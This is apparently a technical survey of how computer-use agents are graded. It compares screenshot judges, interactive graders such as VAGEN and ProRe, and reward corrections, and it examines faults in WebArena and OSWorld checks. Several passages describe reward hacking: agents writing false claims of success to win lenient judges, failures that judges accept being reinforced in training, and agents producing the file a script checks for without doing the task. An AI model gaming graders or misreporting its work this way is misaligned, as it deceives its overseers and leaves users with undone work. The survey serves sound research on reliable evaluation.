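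Which screenshots a judge saw, and how many, seemed to matter surprisingly little. Showing the last three instead of the last five, or the first one and the last two, barely changed accuracy. Varying the number from 1 to 16 moved each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no clear trend. Changing the screenshots did flip some verdicts, but no more than one would expect by chance, since rerunning a judge on the same input with some randomness in its output flips 6–9% of them.

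Removing the agent's text had a much larger effect, and the loss on web tasks was several times the average. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen. They attribute the judges' leniency to this reliance, which leads them to accept confident claims of success.

The agent's text seems to be the most useful evidence, so removing it would make the judge less accurate. But it's also the part that the agent can most easily fill with false claims, so keeping it would let an agent earn reward by writing that it has finished.

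### Does the agent's text cause the leniency?

The explanation is plausible, and the experiment clearly shows that judges use the text. But it doesn't show that they rely on the text more than on the screenshots, because Sun and colleagues don't describe a test without screenshots. A judge given only one screenshot still sees the final screen, and the other screenshots may add little because they largely repeat what that screen and the action log show. A fair comparison would remove all the screenshots in one test and all the text in another.

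The experiment also doesn't show that the text makes judges lenient. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text helped on balance. It could still have caused many of the false acceptances, but Sun and colleagues report only the overall loss of accuracy, not which kind of error increased.

The figures do allow a rough calculation. A verdict has only two possible values, so every flip either turns a correct verdict into a wrong one or the reverse. If x is the share that became wrong and y the share that became correct, then

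x + y = 22.7% and x − y = 7.2%,

which gives x ≈ 15% and y ≈ 7.7%. Judges were wrong on about 16% of runs to begin with, so removing the text corrected nearly half of their original errors while creating about twice as many new ones. Some of these flips are just random variation.

The same totals could arise whether the corrected errors were mostly false acceptances, which would make the explanation plausible, or followed the opposite pattern. The numbers below are invented to fit the reported averages. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 runs and starts with 160 errors, three-quarters of them false acceptances.

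| | False acceptances | False rejections | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the text | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Without it, if the text had made the judge lenient | 42 | 190 | 232 |
| Without it, if the text had helped the judge notice failures | 205 | 27 | 232 |

In both cases, accuracy falls by 7.2 points and about 23% of the verdicts flip. The third row is plausible because an agent's text can reveal a bad plan or a mistyped value that the last five screenshots don't show.

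The large loss on web tasks has a simpler explanation. When a user asks a web agent a question, the agent answers in its last action, so removing the text also removes the answer. Under its prompt, the judge must fail any run that lacks a required answer, so it is likely to reject many good runs. Removing the text would increase false rejections even if the agent's claims had never misled the judge.

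The test that removed only the thoughts is more relevant, because the thoughts contain much of the agent's commentary on its own progress. Accuracy fell by just 1.8 points, so most of the useful information seems to be in the actions and answers. A developer could drop the thoughts without losing much accuracy. It is again unknown whether this would reduce false acceptances, and an agent could still put a false claim in its final answer.

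The same model can also be a lenient judge in one setup and a strict one in another. *StructAgent* (2026) uses Qwen3.5-27B as a judge with WebJudge's method, which picks out key screenshots and leaves out the agent's final response. On 150 human-labelled runs, the judge made 7 false acceptances and 14 false rejections. In OSReward, the same model made about 170 false acceptances and only 11 false rejections. The runs and prompts also differed, so the missing final response may not be the reason.

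A more direct test would change only the closing message of each run, for example by replacing "I have saved the file" with a neutral sentence. If the judge then accepted fewer failed runs and still recognized most successes, that would be good evidence for Sun and colleagues' explanation.

### Voting, longer reasoning and trained judges

A majority vote among the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost. The judges tend to make the same mistakes, with an average κ of about 0.71 between the top judges.

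Sun and colleagues also found that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, which they take to suggest that combining verdicts better could help. However, any pool that includes very strict and very lenient judges will score well on this measure. For example, a judge that always answers "success" and one that always answers "fail" would together reach 100%, even though their verdicts provide no useful information.

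Longer reasoning helps weak judges more than strong ones. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 0.4. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting tested.

Training a judge for the task makes a bigger difference. Sun and colleagues trained two models, called OS-Shepherd, on nearly 100,000 examples of judged runs. Labelling that many by hand would have cost too much, so they had several strong models judge each run and kept only the runs on which almost all the models agreed. They first trained OS-Shepherd to imitate the written judgments, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 examples, most of them failures that looked like successes.

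| | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 76.7% | 40.1% | 1.1% | 39.4% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 60.2% |

The training made the model much less lenient. It rejects more successes, but its false acceptances fell by a larger amount. A version with about four times as many parameters did slightly better on the hard subset but no better overall. Sun and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning stage mainly changed which errors the model made, not how many.

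The main advantage of the small model, OS-Shepherd-9B, is its price. A modest training run for an agent might need 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

There are two reasons for caution. The labels came from judges that tend to make the same mistakes, so when they all misjudged a run, OS-Shepherd learned the wrong verdict. The reported tests also use recorded runs from agents that weren't optimized to satisfy OS-Shepherd. Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment showed that a reward model can do well on such runs and still reinforce a particular kind of failure once a policy trains on it.

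### Correcting for known error rates

A developer can measure how often the judge is wrong and adjust the reward instead of improving the judge. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried this with a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as the judge. It was given only the instruction and the final screenshot. They first compared its verdicts with the correct labels on a separate set of tasks to estimate α, the share of failed attempts it accepted, and β, the share of successful attempts it rejected.

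Let r̃ be the judge's verdict, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The corrected reward is

r̂ = (r̃ − α) / (1 − α − β).

This is the earlier formula for correcting a measured success rate, applied to a single attempt.

On Linux tasks, α was about 0.25 and β about 0.52, so the judge missed more than half of the successes. The denominator is 1 − 0.25 − 0.52 = 0.23. An accepted attempt therefore earns (1 − 0.25)/0.23 ≈ 3.26, and a rejected one earns −0.25/0.23 ≈ −1.09. Individual rewards are far from the true values of 1 and 0, but they come out right on average:

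- A successful attempt has a 48% chance of being accepted, so its average reward is 0.48 × 3.26 − 0.52 × 1.09 ≈ 1.
- A failed attempt has a 25% chance of being accepted, so its average reward is 0.25 × 3.26 − 0.75 × 1.09 ≈ 0.

Sumyk and Kosovan trained agents with the judge's raw verdicts and with the corrected rewards, using a separate agent for each operating system. The table shows success rates on three desktop benchmarks.

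| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Even a poor judge was useful for training, and the correction seemed to help further, though it isn't obvious why. If the error rates are fixed, an agent that truly succeeds with probability p gets an average raw reward of α + (1 − α − β)p. This increases with p, so the raw verdicts already favour better agents. The correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, and Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, in expectation, this doesn't affect the type of algorithm they used. Stretching the rewards may have acted like a higher learning rate, or some of the gains may be chance, since the results include only a single figure for each setup.

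The larger problem, as with the earlier formula, is that training can change the error rates. The correction treats α as the same for every failure, but some failures look much more like successes than others. Suppose an agent finds a way of failing that the judge accepts 90% of the time. With the Linux figures, this failure would earn an average corrected reward of (0.90 − 0.25)/0.23 ≈ 2.8, compared with 1 for a real success. The raw verdicts would also favour it, by 0.90 to 0.48, so the correction leaves an existing problem unsolved.

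A judge's error rate can change even if the agent doesn't trick it. In Sun and colleagues' comparison with OSWorld's scripts, the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37% on runs longer than 16 steps, so an agent that learned to take more steps would face a more lenient judge.

Rosset and colleagues' results suggest that the rates also vary between agents or tasks. On Microsoft's labelled runs of Fara-7B, the Universal Verifier had an α of 0.01 and a β of 0.32. It also accepted 71% of a GPT-5 agent's runs on WebVoyager's tasks. Using the Fara-7B rates to correct this figure gives a true success rate of

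(0.71 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.32) ≈ 1.04,

or 104%, which is impossible. The small sample could explain an error of a few points, but then the agent would still have to succeed almost every time. More likely, the verifier rejected a smaller share of GPT-5's successes than of Fara-7B's.

Sumyk and Kosovan suggest estimating separate error rates for different types of task or application. A developer could also re-estimate these rates during training by periodically labelling a fresh sample of the agent's runs. This would reveal a rising α only if the labels came from something the agent hadn't also learned to fool, such as a judge that can inspect the machine.

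## The same desktop runs graded with and without access to the machine

Shi and colleagues built the Interactive Reward Agent, a judge that can inspect the machine, and compared it with screenshot judges on the same desktop runs. Their benchmark, GUI-RewardBench (July 2026), has 321 runs on Ubuntu in ten application categories. In 192 of them, success depends on an output file, such as a spreadsheet or an exported image. In another 89, it depends on a setting that the final screen may not show. Only the remaining 40 have a result that a judge can normally see.

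A grader can't open files in a recording, so for each test the researchers reset a virtual machine, replay the agent's recorded actions, and then let the grader inspect the result. They began with 327 runs by two agents, replayed each one three times, and dropped six whose final state varied across replays. After every inspection, a script written for that task checks the machine, and its output counts as the correct answer.

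### How the interactive grader works

A script reads the state of the machine but covers only one task, while a screenshot judge covers any task but sees only the screen. The interactive grader covers any task and can also inspect the machine. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the instruction and the two screenshots and proposes N conditions that should hold if the agent succeeded, such as a file existing or a setting having a certain value.
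2. For each condition, the model picks a tool, reads the result, and decides whether it needs to look further. System tools run shell commands and read files. Application tools extract the contents of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. GUI tools click and type in the ordinary interface.
3. The model sets yᵢ to 1 if it has found explicit evidence for condition i, and to 0 otherwise. The reward is the share of conditions that hold, r = (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

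A reward above 0.8 counts as success. With five conditions or fewer, one unmet condition fails the run, because 4/5 is exactly 0.8. Conditions that the grader can't verify also count as unmet, so the design favors rejection.

### What access added

Shi and colleagues ran three models both as plain screenshot judges and as interactive graders.

| Model | Accuracy from screenshots | Accuracy with access | Tokens from screenshots | Tokens with access (median) | Tokens with access (mean) |
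|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.9% | 3,050 | 14,900 | 59,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 85.4% | 3,110 | 23,800 | 120,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.8% | 85.0% | 2,980 | 25,900 | 139,100 |

Access to the machine improved accuracy by 6 to 9 points, whereas switching models changed it by at most 2.5. With GPT-5.5, a typical inspection used about five times as many tokens as a screenshot verdict. The mean was about 20 times as high because a few inspections were very long.

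The interactive grader also breaks the task into conditions, which might help a screenshot judge too, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of access. Shi and colleagues did test the reverse, a grader that could click around the machine but had no list of conditions. Both GPT models still did better than they had from screenshots. Qwen3.6 rejected many more successful runs, apparently because it treated its own failure to find evidence as a sign that the agent had failed.

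### Three runs in detail

In the earlier spreadsheet case, the user wanted the numbers in an "Old ID" column copied into a new column and padded with zeros to seven digits. The agent did this from the command line, but the open window still showed the old version. Working from screenshots, GPT-5.5 gave the run a 0. With access to the machine, the same model needed two commands, one to find the workbook and one to read its cells. It found that all 29 new IDs were right (76 had become 0000076, for example) and gave the run a 1.

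Another user wanted the media player VLC to hide its playback controls, and to keep them hidden after a restart. The final screenshot showed VLC without the controls, but not whether they would stay hidden. The screenshot judge gave 0.75, which seems a fair expression of doubt, but the run was rejected because the cut-off was 0.8. The interactive grader first looked in a folder that didn't exist, then found VLC's settings and read one inconclusive file. It tried to close VLC to restart it, but its clicks missed. It then found the line "qt-minimal-view=1" in another settings file and accepted the run.

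The interactive grader got a third case wrong. A user had asked for a figure to be mirrored horizontally, and the agent flipped it in the image editor GIMP but left a save dialog open. The grader tried to dismiss the dialog, then found "Undo Flip Layer" in GIMP's interface, which proved the flip had happened. It accepted the run because the user hadn't asked for a saved file. The script rejected the run because the image on the disk hadn't changed. The grader had all the access it needed but chose the wrong conditions for success. Shi and colleagues consider this kind of mistake the main source of its remaining errors.

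Some of these errors are debatable. One user asked for the Solarized Dark theme in the terminal, and the agent set up a different dark theme. The grader rejected the run for this, but the script accepts any dark theme, so the benchmark counts it as a false rejection.

The researchers also compared the grader's verdicts with people's on 100 runs of automatically generated tasks. The verdicts matched on 94 runs. The grader rejected the other six, which people considered successful.

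### Training on the interactive grader's verdicts

Shi and colleagues then used the grader, running on Qwen3.6, to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. An agent trained on OSWorld's tasks with rewards from the usual scripts reached a 34.9% success rate on OSWorld. When trained with the interactive grader instead, it reached 34.0%. The difference is about three of the benchmark's 369 tasks, so it may well be chance.

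The third result, which is more useful in practice, is that an agent trained on automatically generated tasks with no scripts reached 33.5%. The generator reused the starting setups of existing tasks and wrote new instructions for them, so the tasks weren't entirely new. But the result suggests that developers could train on many more tasks than they have time to write scripts for.

The experiment didn't train an agent on a screenshot judge's verdicts for comparison, so it doesn't show that giving the grader access to the machine improves training. Another study includes that comparison.

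### VAGEN, ProRe and VeriCUA

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, a grader that starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, which are easy to check. If it can't reach a verdict from these, it looks at earlier screenshots. If it still can't, it runs shell commands or Python code, or uses the interface.

In one run, a user asked the agent to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. The agent clicked the switch, the menu closed, and the agent reported success. VAGEN found no proof of this in the earlier screenshots, so it reopened the menu and found the switch still off. Inspecting the machine prevented a false acceptance here and a false rejection in the spreadsheet case.

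Cui and colleagues also tested VAGEN without its tools for inspecting the machine, keeping the rest of the design the same. On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement with OSWorld's scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about the same as the best screenshot judge. This is a cleaner test of access than Shi and colleagues' comparison, and the effect is smaller. Most of the drop came from removing control of the interface. Removing only the shell and Python lowered agreement by about one point, although VAGEN then needed more steps.

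Training on about 6,000 generated tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's OSWorld success rate from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN's rewards and to 30.5% with ProRe's. Rewards from every screenshot judge tested led to lower success rates than either, which is fairly good evidence that access to the machine helps in training.

*PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier grader for phone apps. It uses one model to decide what to check and a second agent to check it through the phone's interface. If the task was to take two photos, for example, the second agent looks in the gallery for new photos. The first model then compares these findings with the record of the original run.

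Access alone added little to ProRe's accuracy, which was 88.8% without any probing and 89.5% when a simple fixed question guided the second agent's probing. Accuracy reached 93.1% when the first model wrote a specific checking task and compared the two agents' findings claim by claim. Checking a task is easier than doing it, but agents still often fail at it. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, one agent completed 66.7% of the checking tasks and 53.6% of the original ones.

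VeriCUA (Wang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) also divides the work between a small judge, which decides what to check and when to stop, and a separate agent, which carries out the checks through the interface. In one task, every slide in a presentation needed notes. An untrained GPT-5.4 judge requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. The trained judge requested a search for a slide without notes, since finding one would prove failure.

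They trained the judge with a reward that discourages unnecessary checks. A correct verdict earns 1 without a check and 0.7 with one, while a wrong verdict costs 0.7 without a check and 0.3 with one. If the judge has probability q of being right from the recorded screenshots, deciding immediately is worth

q − 0.7(1 − q) = 1.7q − 0.7.

If a check would settle the question, checking is worth 0.7. The judge should therefore check when 1.7q − 0.7 < 0.7, that is, when q is below about 0.82. If checks are less reliable, it should check less often.

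The table compares the four graders. All the figures measure agreement with the benchmarks' own checks.

| Grader | What it may use | Without probing | With probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Reward Agent (GPT-5.5) | Shell, files, document readers, interface | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| VAGEN (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Earlier screenshots, shell, Python, interface | 78.5% | 83.1% |
| ProRe (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Phone interface | 88.8% | 93.1% |
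| VeriCUA (4-billion-parameter judge) | Interface | 74.1% | 82.0% |

The gains can't be used to rank the designs, because the runs differ and the first and third rows include changes besides access. But they do suggest that a grader can benefit a lot without reading files directly. ProRe and VeriCUA still rely on observations, but they can choose which ones to collect after the run has ended. For example, a grader can open a settings page to check something that the agent's last screenshot doesn't show.

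VeriCUA's training results are weaker evidence about the effect of access to the machine. An agent trained on its verdicts solved 47.1% of tasks at least once in four tries, up from 43.9% before training, while one trained with a screenshot judge reached 45.4%. But VeriCUA requested a check of the machine in only about 4% of cases during that training, so much of its advantage probably came from reading the recorded screenshots better.

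### Strict judges here, lenient judges elsewhere

Shi and colleagues also tested four screenshot judges from earlier work. The table shows the judges' errors beside those of the interactive grader. The descriptions of what each judge reads come from Cui and colleagues, who tested the same four.

| Judge | Evidence | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistRL | Final screenshot, last two actions | 9 of 150 failures | 59 of 171 successes |
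| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 8 of 150 | 61 of 171 |
| ZeroGUI | All screenshots | 28 of 150 | 76 of 171 |
| WebRL | Final screenshot, all actions | 0 of 150 | 170 of 171 |
| Interactive grader (GPT-5.5) | First and last screenshots, the machine | 8 of 169 | 34 of 152 |

All four screenshot judges mostly rejected true successes, but the judges in the OSReward benchmark made three false acceptances for every false rejection. Before it could probe, ProRe's model also wrongly accepted more runs (7.7%) than it wrongly rejected (3.4%).

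When the final screen looks the same whether or not the agent saved the file, the direction of a judge's errors depends on its default. A judge that accepts unless it sees a problem will make false acceptances, while one that rejects unless it sees proof will make false rejections. GUI-RewardBench has many such tasks, since 281 of its 321 runs depend on files or hidden settings. This gives a judge's default more influence on the results, but something other than the missing evidence must determine the default.

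The cut-off score is one possible explanation. Shi and colleagues describe in detail five successful runs that GPT-5.5 rejected from screenshots, with scores of 0.75, 0.75, 0.55, 0.10 and 0. A cut-off of 0.5 would have accepted three of them, but presumably some failed runs as well. OSReward's judges give a verdict of success or failure instead of a score, so a judge can accept a run it rates as probably successful.

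The amount of evidence also matters. Cui and colleagues ran several judges, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same runs and compared their verdicts with OSWorld's scripts and with human labels. The figures below, calculated from their results, are the number of false acceptances per false rejection.

| Judge | Evidence | Compared with scripts | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistRL | Final screenshot, last two actions | 1.0 | 0.4 |
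| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots, all actions | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Compared with the human labels, the judge leaned towards rejection when it saw one screenshot and slightly towards acceptance when it saw 15, mainly because it recognized more of the successes. OSReward's judges saw five screenshots along with the agent's thoughts and actions, so they had more reasons to accept a run than a judge that saw only the first and last screens.

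The labels also affect whether judges look lenient or strict. Two annotators agreed that OSWorld's scripts had rejected 34 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no failures that the scripts had accepted. When a judge correctly accepts one of those 34, a comparison with the script counts it as a false acceptance. This makes judges look more lenient than they are, but it can't explain the conflict. OSReward's main labels came from people, and judges look strict on GUI-RewardBench even though its labels came from scripts.

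Two results remain hard to explain. Judged against human labels, ZeroGUI was slightly lenient in Cui and colleagues' tests, but in GUI-RewardBench it made 76 false rejections and 28 false acceptances, despite seeing many screenshots. WebRL accepted 77% of successes in Cui and colleagues' tests but only one of 171 in GUI-RewardBench. Shi and colleagues suggest that WebRL did badly because it was built for web tasks, but Cui and colleagues also used it on desktop tasks.

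The underlying model may be the main difference, but Shi and colleagues don't say which model they used for the four older judges. Someone could test this possibility by running the same model, prompt and cut-off on both GUI-RewardBench and OSReward, with and without the agent's text.

Graders that probe can also be strict, in their case because they may miss evidence that exists. When ProRe's second agent had only the simple fixed question, false acceptances fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of runs, but false rejections rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. With the complete design, both rates were 3.4%.

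The rule for combining verdicts can have a similar effect. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that automate recurring tasks. One judge inspects the machine and another reviews the steps. A run usually passes only if both approve, and an abstention by the first counts as a failure. Together, the judges accepted only 11% to 40% of the programs that reliably worked.

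### Graders that change what they inspect

A grader that can click and type can also change the result it is judging. In the GIMP case, the grader tried to dismiss a save dialog. If it had clicked "Save" instead, it might have finished the agent's task and then correctly reported a saved image. In training, this would reward an agent for leaving its work unsaved. The attempt to restart VLC carried a similar risk, because some programs write their settings to disk only when they close.

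The GUI-RewardBench results suggest that this sometimes happened. The scripts ran after each inspection and counted 171 successes when the graders only looked at screenshots. The count was 164 after inspections with GPT-5.4, 157 with Qwen3.6 and 152 with GPT-5.5, even though the agents' recorded actions were the same. Replays can also differ by chance, but the researchers had already removed the runs with unstable results, which made up less than 2% of the original set.

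This affects the accuracy figures. Suppose that GPT-5.5's inspections spoiled 19 successful runs and changed nothing else. If the grader then rejected all 19, the benchmark would count 19 correct verdicts, although the agent had succeeded each time. Measured against what the agent left behind, accuracy would be

(279 − 19) / 321 ≈ 81%,

instead of 86.9%. At the other extreme, all eight of the grader's false acceptances could be among the spoiled runs, and accuracy would be about 86%. The advantage over screenshots would survive either way, but it could be as small as 2.5 points.

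VeriCUA's tests avoid this problem because Wang and colleagues recorded the correct answer before any probing and gave each trial a fresh replay of the run. They also told the probing agent not to save, delete or edit anything. The agent could still do so by mistake, but that wouldn't change the recorded answer.

Suh and colleagues enforce their restrictions in software. Their grader opens databases in read-only mode, and a filter blocks a list of shell commands that change things. This is safer than instructing the grader not to change anything, though the list can miss a command. Making an ordinary interface read-only is much harder, because even opening an email can mark it as read.

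Cui and colleagues had VAGEN inspect the same machine several times and take a majority vote. They tested it with and without two restrictions, an instruction not to change anything and a second model that checked its actions. VAGEN did only slightly worse without them, so its inspections probably seldom destroyed important evidence. The researchers still recommend running such graders in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions.

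Read-only access also rules out some useful tests, such as restarting VLC to see whether a setting lasts. A grader could do this safely on a copy of the virtual machine, but Cui and colleagues note that restoring saved copies is slow and takes a lot of storage. The grader could instead replay the agent's actions on a new machine, but Wang and colleagues point out that this may not reproduce the state the agent left, which can include unsaved edits and open dialogs. On a live website or a user's own computer, both options may be unavailable, and a careless check could place an order or delete a file.

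## Scripted checks in WebArena and OSWorld

Most tests of interactive graders treat the verdicts of a benchmark's own scripts as correct. But a script may check for the wrong thing, and the agent may have been able to change what the script reads. WebArena and OSWorld, two widely used benchmarks for web and desktop agents, have had both problems.

### What WebArena's checks read

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. The researchers run these sites themselves, so they can reset them before a test and look up the records afterwards. Their checks use three kinds of evidence.

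| What the check reads | What produced it | Example task | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer | The agent | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is "Samantha Jones" |
| The address of the page left open | The agent's navigation | Open the merge requests assigned to me | The address is that of the filtered list |
| The site's content | The site, from its records | Post a question about whether I need a car in NYC | The newest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

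When a task asks for information, reading the agent's answer is less risky than reading a closing message such as "Your flight has been booked", because the answer is what the user asked for and the script compares it with a reference. Some tasks require an exact match. Others only require the answer to contain the reference text, so an answer that names the right customer among several wrong ones would pass. When the wording can vary widely, GPT-4 judges whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. None of these methods can distinguish an agent that looked up the answer from one that guessed it.

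Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the correct response is "N/A". Judging from the published success rates, there are about 36 of these tasks, so an agent that gave up on every task would score about 4%. A GPT-4 agent instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

The final URL is good evidence that the agent succeeded when the user only wants to see a page. But an agent can also end up on the right page by accident, or because it ran out of steps there.

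For tasks that change something, the script uses a database query, a request to the site's API, or code that selects part of a web page. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark with the same types of check, describes the last method as reading chosen elements of the page after the agent has acted. The page is technically an observation, but the site generates it from its own records, so this method is close to a state-grounded check.

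The weak point in the forum example is the phrase the script searches for. The script reads the right post, but it would fail one asking "Do I need a car in New York?" and pass one warning people never to keep "a car in NYC".

### How often WebArena rejects correct work

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often the original checks wrongly failed a run. They ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena in four setups, and people reviewed every run that the checks had failed. In two setups, the agent received a written guide to the usual procedure for many of the tasks.

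| Setup | Successes according to the checks | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guide | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, guide | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps, no guide | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, guide | 51 | 63 |

The checks missed 16% to 25% of the successes in each setup. Common causes were correct answers in an unexpected format and changes to the site that the script didn't recognise. Some agents also got a valid result but ended the run in a way the check couldn't handle.

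These errors can distort comparisons between agents. According to the scripted checks, the agent without a guide succeeded on six fewer tasks when allowed 25 steps than when allowed 15. After the review, the difference was one task.

The reviewers corrected only false rejections, so the study can't show how many failed runs the checks accepted. If they accepted any, the reviewed totals are too high.

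### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* is a revision of the benchmark by the software company ServiceNow, which audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected the checks. These changes reduced false rejections by about 11% for the agent ServiceNow tested.

Agents now must answer in a fixed structure, with separate fields for the type of task, the outcome and any data. The script converts the data to a standard form before comparing it, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. This replaces the search for matching text and the GPT-4 judge. Agents also report a specific reason for failure instead of "N/A".

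The type of task matters because an agent can reach the right page without understanding the request. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the user asks for data, but the agent only opens the page that contains it. The original check passed this run, but the new one fails it.

The larger change, described in ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, is that the script now checks what happened on the site by reading a log of the messages between the browser and the site. For a new forum post, for example, it can look for a request that submits the right text and a reply indicating that the site accepted it. The log doesn't depend on the page layout, and researchers can use it to grade a run again later without restarting the site.

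*WebArena Verified* describes this as verifying the site's backend state, but the log records requests and replies, not the site's final state. If an agent made the right edit and later undid it by mistake, the log would still contain the successful request. A check that accepts any matching request would pass the run, while inspecting the final page would reveal the error.

The log can also cause false rejections. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) introduces Baya, an agent that writes a program to communicate with a site directly instead of clicking through its pages. Baya can create the requested forum post without sending the browser request that the new check expects. Its developers therefore went back to checking the site's content. They also converted tasks that depended on the final address into questions whose answers appear only on the right page.

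Even after the revision, Baya's developers also judged that 42 of the 623 single-site tasks they considered were ambiguous or impossible to complete reliably.

### One OSWorld check, step by step

A separate host computer runs OSWorld's checks. In the PDF task from OSWorld's documentation, the page to save is a post on the AI researcher Lilian Weng's blog. The check combines that task's settings with the general procedure that Xie and colleagues describe:

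1. The host starts a virtual machine from a saved snapshot, opens Chrome and loads the blog post.
2. The agent works with the mouse and keyboard until it declares that it has finished or runs out of steps.
3. If the task's settings call for it, the host prepares the machine for inspection, for example by saving a file or reopening an application.
4. The host copies the PDF from the folder where the agent was supposed to save it.
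5. A function called compare_pdfs compares this copy with a PDF made from the same web address, and the result determines the score.

For a task about a setting, the host retrieves the relevant data. To check whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, for example, it reads Chrome's cookies from the virtual machine.

The third step can decide whether a run passes. In one task about tab stops in a LibreOffice Writer document, the host brings the document's window to the front and presses Ctrl+S before it copies the file, so an agent that made the right edit but never saved it can pass. In the earlier GIMP case, the script rejected an agent that had flipped the image but not saved it. Either rule can be reasonable, and whoever writes the check chooses between them. A script that saves the file before checking it also changes what it inspects, as interactive graders sometimes do.

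### Faults in OSWorld's checks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed 361 of OSWorld's tasks and found serious errors in about 10% of them, a rate it considers normal for an AI benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes an earlier effort by the benchmark's developers to fix about 300 reported problems. The first three examples below come from Epoch AI and the last two from XLANG Lab.

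| Task | Problem with the check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th | It required both times to be 12PM, which the user never mentioned | Rejects correct work |
| Zoom out "a little bit" from 260% | It accepted any lower zoom, even an unusable 10% | Accepts bad work |
| Calculate a "medium price" from a table | The reference answer was 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27 | Rejects correct work |
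| Double-space the first two paragraphs | It didn't allow for both ways of treating the empty line between them | Rejects correct work |
| Change the background in the code editor VS Code | It treated the task as impossible, but an extension could do it | Rejects correct work |

In most of these cases, the script could read the state, but its author was mistaken about what a correct result would look like.

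The starting state can also be wrong. In one task, the user wants a picture inserted at the cursor, so the host first presses the down arrow eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line. If Writer hasn't finished loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else. An agent could then follow the instruction exactly and still put the picture in the wrong place.

About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. In one that involves finding a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor, the script looks for page elements at exact positions in the site's code, so a redesign could make the task impossible to pass.

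XLANG Lab mostly changed the checks rather than the tasks, so that new scores would stay comparable with old ones. It added alternative reference solutions and made many comparisons more tolerant, for example by ignoring tiny differences between images. More tolerant comparisons reject fewer correct results, but they could also pass an agent that failed to make a small change the user wanted.

All this took about ten people roughly two months, even though the developers had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release. They concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

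### OSWorld 2.0

The strongest agents now do well on OSWorld-Verified. *StateAct*, which presents a system that has a model work mainly through code instead of the screen, reports 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 on its own and 81.9% with the system. The difference is fewer than four tasks. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, about 36 tasks have serious errors, so a gap this small is weak evidence that one agent is better.

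OSWorld 2.0 is a newer and much harder benchmark with 108 tasks, some of which take hundreds of steps. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks working from screenshots and 26.9% with StateAct, which the developers said was the best result so far. With credit for partly completed tasks, the scores were 54.8% and 61.6%.

Accurate checks also matter more in longer tasks. Suppose full success requires ten conditions to hold, and the check for each wrongly fails 1% of the time. If these errors are independent, an agent that does everything right will still be graded as failing nearly 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

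### The agent has been using the machine that the script reads

OSWorld compares files on the host, where the agent can't edit the comparison code. But the files come from the virtual machine where the agent has just been working, often with broad permissions. According to Epoch AI, an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, and another 30% mostly with a terminal and Python scripts. Epoch AI also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install extra software packages during a task. StateAct's main agent passes only 1.1% of its steps to a helper that uses the screen.

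Working this way is legitimate, and a good check shouldn't penalize it. But an agent that can edit almost any file can also produce what the script checks for without doing the task, as with the empty res.png. It could do this by accident, for example by adding the right line to a program's settings file in a place where the program ignores it. A script that searches the file for that line would accept the run, although nothing has changed for the user.

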